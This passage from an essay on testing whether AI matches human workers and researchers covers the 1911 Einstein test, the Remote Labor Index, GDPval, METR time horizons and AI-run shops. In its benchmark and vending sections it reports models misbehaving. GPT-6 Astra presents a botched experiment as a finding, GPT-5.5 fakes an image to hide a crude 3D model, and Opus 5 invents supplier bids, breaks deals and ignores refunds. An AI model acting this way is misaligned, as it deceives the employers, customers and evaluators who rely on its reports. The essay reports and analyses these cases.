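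### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of original thinking. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. The cutoff would exclude the thousands of explanations of the theory that modern models are trained on, so the system would have to discover the theory rather than repeat it.

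The year matters because by 1911 Einstein had already realised that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. He still lacked the equations relating matter to the curvature of space and time, and the right geometry, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with from 1912. The system would therefore start with some of Einstein's best clues but would have to find the geometry and the equations itself.

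A tester could check the answer partly by calculation. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory couldn't explain all of the rotation. General relativity adds an extra angle on each orbit:

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the mass of the Sun, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is half the length of the orbit's long axis and $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds a century, which is almost exactly the missing amount. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The observations were available in 1911, so a system could test its own theory against them without waiting for a new experiment.

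A tester could easily help the system too much. Asking whether gravity might be a form of geometry, for example, gives away the main idea. If the system produces 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks the right one, the physicist has supplied the judgement. The system should have to choose one theory and explain why it is better than the others.

The training data would also need careful cleaning. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and library records sometimes give the wrong date. A few paragraphs about Einstein's theory in a supposedly older book could spoil the result.

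Researchers have started to train language models entirely on old texts. A team from the universities of Zurich and Cologne made Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training texts stop at different years, the earliest being 1913. The team built them to study how people thought in the past, not to discover physics. They trained each model on about 80 billion tokens, hundreds of times less text than a leading modern model gets. A model may be poor at physics because it had so little training rather than because it lacks originality, and there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a much better one with present methods.

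Hassabis's test is also much harder than a test of human-level AI would normally need to be. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same evidence and failed to find general relativity, but nobody would say they lacked general intelligence. The "Nobel-caliber" discovery in the bet between Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is a similarly high standard. Passing either test would be very strong evidence of creativity, but failing wouldn't show that a system was below human level, because almost no one with a PhD has made a discovery of that kind.

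### Results or researchers

People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether AI has reached the level of a PhD. Some think only the results matter, not how a machine reached them. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, mathematicians can use it whether or not Claude understood what it was doing. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's October results, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, has already saved the number theorist Dongryul Kim from several technical difficulties in his own research. It helped him even though nobody had finished checking the proof and he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

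Others think a doctorate certifies that a person can do independent research. The thesis is evidence of that ability, but examiners also question the student because a good thesis might be the supervisor's work or a lucky discovery. Even an important result cannot show by itself that a machine is an independent researcher.

A mathematician who commented on the article in Am I Stronger Yet? objected to the assumption that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without good judgement, the ability to manage complexity and real insight. Any person who proved it would certainly need all of these. But the commenter conceded that AI might prove it through some kind of brute force instead, the way computers won at chess.

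We still can't tell which of these happened. The proof has 17 million lines, and a person helped choose the approach, so it doesn't show that Claude had every quality a human author would have needed. But mathematicians have barely begun to read the proof, so it would also be hasty to dismiss it as brute force.

The value of a proof also depends partly on what people learn from it. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that if AI solved open problems without providing insight, mathematicians might still have to do the real work of advancing the field. After the Riemann announcement, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London similarly said that mathematics had always been about building and understanding structures as well as proving results. This is a fair reason to want better explanations, but a weaker one to deny that a proof is a contribution, since mathematicians often spend years making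 sense of a difficult proof by a human colleague.

The first view is right for someone deciding whether to use AI in research, because if an answer is correct and useful, it makes little difference whether its author deserves a doctorate. But claims about human-level AI need the second view, because they concern what a system could do next, on a question nobody has prepared for it. By that standard, present systems have produced contributions far beyond those of most doctorates without having shown that they can do everything else a doctoral student does.

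The gap also depends on the subject. In mathematics, Lean can often check definitively whether a proof is correct, so a system can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail. Kirgis's agents had no equivalent way to check whether their research was interesting or their data was adequate, and those were the decisions they got wrong. Historians and biologists constantly make similar decisions. AI could therefore do the work of a PhD in pure mathematics well before it could complete one in most other subjects.

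A better test would give new, unpublished questions to AI systems and first-year doctoral students in several fields. Both would have a supervisor, the same limits on outside help, and enough time to abandon a bad idea and start again. Examiners who didn't know which candidates were human would read the papers and then question each candidate in writing. This would be slow and expensive, but it would show whether human beginners share the agents' poor judgement.

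## Doing a knowledge worker's tasks

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, the last item on MIRI's list, as a replacement for the Turing test. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

Employers routinely judge whether work is acceptable, so the test already has a passing standard. The fraction of knowledge work that AI can do is harder to define, because it depends on whether we count occupations or workers. Receptionists and convention planners are each one occupation, but there are far more receptionists.

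The list also changes as machines improve. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of people who once did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators took over their work but couldn't do the new jobs they trained for. The researchers argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would be different, because it would probably have the general abilities that let people learn new jobs. This assumes that its developers hadn't trained it too closely on the existing tasks.

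Nilsson preferred teachable systems to ones built for a single job, and he thought the ability to learn had to be there from the start. Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference using Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson to call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and get people to score the relevant data. The group compares this to operating on a person's brain before every new kind of task.

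### From jobs to remote work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming people is a higher standard than doing a job acceptably, but a system doesn't have to meet it for all of that work. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of work, or whether physical work counts.

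Many later definitions leave out physical work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In November 2026 he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that definition. He also pointed out that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

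Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a drop-in remote worker in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He described an AI that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently for weeks to finish a large project. He thought this was plausible by 2027.

Aschenbrenner argued that a drop-in AI worker could have a sudden economic effect, because companies already know how to take on a remote employee, whereas getting much out of a chatbot requires them to reorganise their work, which takes years. Doing the job is a much stricter test than answering a prompt well. A drop-in worker would have to learn who does what, where the files are and which instructions people actually follow, which takes a new employee weeks.

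Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, turned this into a test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test gives a machine or a skilled professional a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

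Ng objects to ordinary benchmarks mainly because developers know what is in them and tune their models to match, at least indirectly. He also thinks companies claim to be close to AGI by lowering the standard, and says it would be good if every system failed his test.

Of these proposals, this one is closest to what Nilsson wanted, because the judge teaches the machine a job. But doing one job doesn't show that a system could do most others, so judges would have to repeat the test with bookkeeping, event planning and many other jobs. Supervising each candidate for days would be expensive. Most researchers instead give a finished system a fixed set of tasks and grade its output.

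### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from other sources and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checking.

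Each project has a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another required a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise those averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

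An AI system gets the brief and the files, then works without further instructions. Three people compare its work with the professional's. A project passes if most of them decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work, and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers tried marking each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

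The three evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the work failed, and two people who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Evaluators spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each piece, so they could have missed faults that a client would find later.

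In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data.

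The best score has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reproduces the ranking of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, one project fewer. Fable 5.2 passed about 99 of the 240 projects. Chance alone could move its score by about six percentage points in either direction, far less than its lead.

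The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months. That matches the figures in the table, but two more doublings would take the score past 160%, so the pace must slow. The remaining projects may also be harder. Welingelichte Kringen reports that systems still struggle most with projects whose files must match, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

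### How much the tools helped

Better software around the models accounts for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the original systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Some used Linux computers, which don't run popular programs such as Photoshop. The organisers later improved the tools and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

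By July the harness was much better. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when the project needed one, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. With this help, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's score. The choice of model therefore also made a large difference, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. The organisers gave Fable 5 more because it was more expensive to run and they wanted few projects to hit the limit.

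The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* originally gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Counting every missing project as a failure would have reduced the score to 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

A high automation rate doesn't always make AI the cheaper choice. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on all 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 it passed, which is more than the average freelancer's fee. At the same limit, Fable 5.2's higher score would lower the cost to about $360 per passed project. The true costs were probably lower because most projects finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which submissions were good enough.

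AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier AI models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it from different sides to notice the fake, and AI systems are still poor at using such programs. The automated judge still ranked the AI models roughly correctly, so it could help developers compare them.

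### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. Patwardhan and colleagues, who introduced it in September 2025, started with the nine industries that contribute most to American economic output and chose 44 occupations that involve a lot of work on computers. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

One task is to prepare a price quote for a hospital supplier's client, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards that the model has to find online. Another is to write an email answering a question about a government savings plan. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

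An expert in the occupation then sees two pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model, without knowing which is which. The expert chooses the better one or calls it a tie. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied in 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

OpenAI has since developed an internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than its predecessor. Without a starting score, this gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

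### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting, but had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests differ in almost every decision their designers made:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Written for the test by professionals |
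| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Usual files | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Pass mark | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's | An expert prefers it to the professional's, or calls it a tie |
| Left out | Talking to the client, teamwork, physical work | Talking to the client, searching through messy files, physical work |

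There is good evidence against the most obvious explanation, which is the length of the tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, systems did no worse on the long ones. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, consists of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law tasks that take people only about two hours. The best score in February was 30%, well below the scores on GDPval's seven-hour tasks.

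File types probably explain more. AI models have learned mainly from text and code, and they are much better at writing a report than at adjusting a 3D model in a professional program. They are also worse at noticing errors in pictures. The Remote Labor Index includes many visual projects partly because evaluators had to judge the results on a web page, which ruled out work such as back-end web development. It also leaves out most of Upwork's categories, so the 41.3% figure for its projects can't be applied to remote work as a whole.

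The results also depend on the pass mark. An expert can prefer a model's report to a professional's even if a client would reject both. The freelance evaluators instead had to decide whether the work was good enough to buy. They also knew which version was the professional's, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their verdicts. Researchers could measure the effect of the pass mark by having the same experts mark GDPval's tasks again, this time judging whether each piece of work is good enough to buy.

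Both tests also make it easy to find the right information. An office worker has to search through old drafts and files about other clients, but the AI systems receive only the relevant files. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, which may be one reason its scores are lower. Its tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so the lower scores don't prove that irrelevant files are the problem.

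Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on these tests would not mean AI could replace whole professions. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers have begun to do. Their conclusion seems right, since none of the tests require a system to find out what a client really wants.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite criticism of GDPval in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think GDPval covers too many ordinary occupations, chosen by their share of the economy, and should concentrate on the fields where advanced AI will have the most effect. Their own benchmark leaves out government and property and includes chip design, biology and cybersecurity. That is a sensible way to track the most expensive models, but estimating Nilsson's fraction requires the ordinary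 occupations, because most people work in them.

### Work that is almost good enough

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored each piece of work by how much of the company's standard for employees the work met.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented this as an important finding about the models.

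Later results were similar. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both of these newer models, and four others, fell short of the standard for employees.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't show how AI would do in most offices. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks that models can do makes the rest of the set harder, so their failure on every remaining task is slightly less surprising than it seems. But the trial does show that a model can earn much of the credit for a task without producing acceptable work. An employer may save some time if only a third of a report has to be redone, but will still need an employee who can tell which third is wrong.

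### How small errors add up

Office work has the same weakness as making coffee, because one failed step can ruin the whole job. If a system gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

With twenty steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so a system that looks very reliable in a short test can fail most long projects. Small improvements also have a large effect. The chance of finishing without a mistake falls to one half after about 13 steps at 95% reliability per step, but only after about 69 steps at 99%.

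The sum changes if the system can check its work. Let $p$ be its chance of getting a step right and $d$ the share of its mistakes that it notices. If it can retry each of those once, its chance of completing the step correctly becomes:

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

Starting from 95%, this gives:

| Mistakes it notices | Success per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 36% |
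| Half | 97.4% | 77% | 59% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% | 95% |

Noticing mistakes is therefore as important as avoiding them. The Center for AI Safety found that the agents doing the work were too optimistic about what they had made, and that a separate critic improved the results. A system that takes its own mistake for a discovery, as happened in Astra's failed experiment, has no reason to try again.

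Retrying doesn't always help. A careless checker may reject good work, and the second version may be worse. Mistakes in different steps also often have the same cause. If a system misunderstands 5% of briefs but makes no other mistakes, it will succeed 95% of the time however many steps there are, and redoing a step won't correct the misunderstanding. It would do better to ask the client a question at the start, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index allows.

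An employer also needs to know whether a system will do the same task equally well next month. AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of financial analysis, counts the questions a model gets right on all five attempts. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 62.5% of the questions. If all the questions were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time to get that score, since $0.91^5$ is about 0.62. More probably, the model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. That would suit an employer better, because people could learn which work to give it.

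### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, combines task length and reliability in one number, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from a few seconds to many hours. They timed people doing many of the tasks, estimated the time for the rest, and had each model attempt the tasks repeatedly.

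The researchers then fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the human time increases:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, and $k$ is how steeply the model's success rate falls as $t$ grows. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the model succeeds half the time, so $h_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it may fail some ten-minute tasks.

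The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/k}}$$

In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes $k$ about 0.8. On this curve, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. Because the decline is gradual, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute, though METR can't measure such high reliability accurately with its tasks.

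Much of the difference arises because small errors compound. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results roughly follow this pattern. The measured figure is lower, probably because length isn't the only thing that makes a task difficult, and a model fails some short tasks every time.

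Which horizon to use depends on how serious a failure would be. The 50% horizon may be fine for a program that an automatic test can check in seconds, but a company that can't easily check the work will need one closer to 99%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 137 minutes to 214, though the model hadn't changed. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons have still risen steeply since 2023, when GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes, and estimates of their recent doubling time range from about three months to a little over four.

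By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of at least 16 hours. It said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. METR's January set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, up from 14. Once a model can do most of those, a few failures determine the estimate, and one badly designed task could move it by hours. The lower limit shows that the model can do long software tasks, but not whether its horizon is closer to 20 hours or 60.

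Making longer tasks is slow and expensive, because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to establish the human time. METR has also started to estimate AI's effect on work more directly. In a November 2026 report, described in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

A time horizon measured on software may not apply to other work. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the freelance projects, but the curve fitted badly because the systems' success didn't fall as human time increased. The systems failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only a few minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that take people hours. The freelancers reported their own hours, and errors in those reports could hide a weak relationship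 between length and difficulty. But the reported hours matched the fees fairly well, so length probably is a poor guide to difficulty in such a varied set of projects. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI could finish a drawing that takes an architect two days.

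## Replacing the worker

An AI that can do every task in a job description may still be unable to hold the job. A project in the Remote Labor Index or GDPval starts with a brief and ends when the work is delivered. An employee also has to learn how the workplace runs, get on with colleagues, handle unexpected cases and answer for mistakes.

Economists often describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which AI may do unevenly. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, give the example of preparing a tax return. Someone has to gather the client's documents, calculate taxable income, enter the data, check the return, talk to the client and authorise the return for submission. The researchers split 19,281 such tasks, from nearly 900 American occupations, into about 99,000 smaller pieces. They had language models from three companies rate the pieces,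 then combined the ratings into an exposure score for each task:

$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3}$$

$A$ is the percentage of time that AI could save on the task, and $B$ is the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard on its own. $C$ is the percentage on which people keep an advantage, because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement that is hard to put into words. If these were 80, 60 and 30, the exposure score would be 70.

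Every return would still need some human work, so that score wouldn't mean that AI could replace 70% of tax preparers. But if AI saved 80% of each preparer's time, one person could serve five times as many clients. Unless demand also grew, the firm would need fewer preparers. AI can therefore eliminate jobs even if it can't do every part of any of them.

### Learning on the job

Patel has argued that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle to AI replacing workers. Employees are usually much more useful after six months than on their first day, because they remember which clients are difficult and what went wrong last time. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while it works. It can write notes and search them later, but that helps only if it looks up the right note at the right moment.

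Am I Stronger Yet? gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to keep up with new features and bugs and decide when and whom to ask for help. The researchers and technologists behind the article broadly agreed in early 2025 that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome, and they expected this to require major changes to how models are built.

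Patel gives a good counterargument to his own position in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Much office work consists of common tasks, and developers can train a model for those in advance. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing software would not be worth training, because they would run out of time, and even if they finished, they could work on only one project at once. Developers can train a model that way because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

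Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill. If people use the skill a billion times, the training costs one cent per use. If the skill is one firm's own way of filing invoices, which comes up 500 times a year, the training costs $20,000 per use in the first year. A new employee could learn it in an afternoon. Continual learning is therefore most valuable for knowledge that is rare or local, and jobs differ in how much such knowledge they require.

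Patel's examples of predictable jobs are bank teller and travel agent, which he says machines automated long before today's AI. Machines have not replaced everyone in either job. He thinks software engineers, by contrast, face unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, when he was writing, largely because AI makes them more useful. He says AI companies plan to deal with the less predictable jobs by first automating AI research, then using the automated researchers to work out how to make models learn efficiently.

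### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and putting the product on sale (Fortune, *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, 2023). He expected a machine to pass within two years. In January 2026 he still described the test as a milestone to watch for, and he now specified that the AI must make the money legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

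The task covers much of what short tests leave out. Am I Stronger Yet? points out that the AI would have to decide when to abandon an idea, choose whom to hire, avoid being cheated and keep track of everything that had happened to the business.

The pass mark is a strange one for human-level AI, though, because most people given $100,000 couldn't turn it into $1 million either. It also leaves room for luck. Imagine a gambler who makes fair bets until the $100,000 has become either $1 million or nothing. On average, fair bets neither gain nor lose money, so the chance of success, $p$, must satisfy:

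$$p \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

The gambler therefore succeeds 10% of the time with no business ability. Requiring a real product rules out the casino, but a developer could still start dozens of risky businesses and announce only the one that worked. A tester would have to count the failures, set a time limit and give some human entrepreneurs the same amount of money for comparison.

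### A year with a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the start-up Andon Labs, is a much smaller version of this kind of test. A model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay.

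A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to keep its plans consistent for far longer than in an ordinary benchmark. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance over five runs ($15,515), followed by Claude Opus 5 ($11,182).

Astra multiplied its starting money by 31, well beyond Suleyman's tenfold target. But $500 is a tiny sum for a machine in a busy city, and a business that starts with $100,000 needs far more customers to grow as fast. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' own estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, around four times Astra's balance. That estimate doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

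The balance also doesn't show how a model made its money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that when models ran competing vending machines with instructions to make more money than the others, Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An employer would care about the lies as well as the profit, and Suleyman's word "legally" would rule out only some of those lies.

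### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Anthropic's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

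Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

The discounts are the failure most relevant to Patel's argument, because Claudius acknowledged the mistake but didn't learn to avoid it. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

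Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results in the second phase. Claudius ran on newer models and had a web browser, software for tracking customers and a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A human shopkeeper would probably have started doing this after a few bad sales, but the staff noticed the pattern and wrote the rule for Claudius.

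A second AI, installed as Claudius's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model, which gave them the same blind spots.

Neither agent coped well with the unexpected. They were about to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

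Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know the law on onions either. Anthropic's staff were also trying to trick Claudius, which made the job harder than running an ordinary office shop. But real businesses have dishonest customers too, and the agents still needed a lot of human help. The agents did worse in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters also tried to outwit them. Futurism reports that the AI there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

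### A shop with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 to open and run a real shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

The budget happens to match Suleyman's. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of it was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on using Claude. Luna's prices may have been part of the problem, since it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But new shops often lose money in their first months, and these figures don't include a similar shop with a human manager.

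Luna's handling of staff is easier to judge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna did nothing about it for months because it had forgotten its own attendance policy. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

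The policy was in Luna's records the whole time, so storage was not the problem. A human manager who had written the rule would remember it each time the employee walked in late. In July, running on a newer model, Luna recorded "no issue" when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

People kept some of a manager's responsibilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. According to etailment, the lab had to step in several times because Luna neglected employment law. The lab would also have to defend any dismissal that an employee challenged in court, so it has good reason to keep the final decision on dismissals.

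Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona saw pastries going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering any fresh food. Customers who came in for lunch walked out, and the café was still losing money in November. If this account is accurate, Mona pursued a sensible aim, reducing waste, in a way that hurt the business.

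### What people produce with AI

Most firms use AI alongside employees, and researchers can measure how much more those employees produce. In a study of 802 software developers, He and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised the number of software releases by only 30%.

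The difference between tasks and jobs could explain much of that gap. Suppose coding originally takes a share $f$ of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases will then rise by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/2.8}$$

This gives 1.3 when $f$ is about 0.36, so the two figures would be consistent if coding were a little over a third of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. The calculation is only an illustration, since 180% was the largest increase and developers may also write more code that nobody releases, but it shows why doubling a developer's pull requests is far from replacing the developer.

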